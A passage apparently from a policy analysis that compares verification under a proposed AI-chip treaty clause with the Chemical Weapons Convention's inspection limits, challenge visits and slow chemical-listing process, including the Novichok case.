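States would argue most about the residual layer, because it depends on which chips belong together and what the verifier may ask. The chemical convention avoids some of these arguments by requiring little. If a state requests help compiling its list of unscheduled sites, it and the OPCW consult to settle any questions about whether the list is complete. The convention also delayed inspections of these sites until its fourth year, and it limits each state to at most 20 inspections a year for Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites combined. India has over 600 such sites, so the limit allows about one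 visit per site every 30 years.

States may have accepted a wide layer partly because the checks on it were weak. Paragraph 4 of the AI clause is much stronger, since it allows questions and visits at undeclared sites. A government could reasonably fear that a rival would use such visits to look around military computing centres. Limiting the number of visits would reduce that fear, but it would also reduce the chance of finding hidden hardware.

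Moving items onto the list could also be slow. The Novichok proposal took almost 20 months to come into effect, and Russia would agree to it only if its own additions were accepted. With AI chips, a state might block the listing of its own company's product until a rival's product was listed too. NVIDIA's H20 stayed outside US controls for about 17 months, so a treaty body that took as long as the OPCW could list a chip after its maker had moved on to the next one. In the meantime, the verifier would at least learn about large groups of those chips from the short entries.
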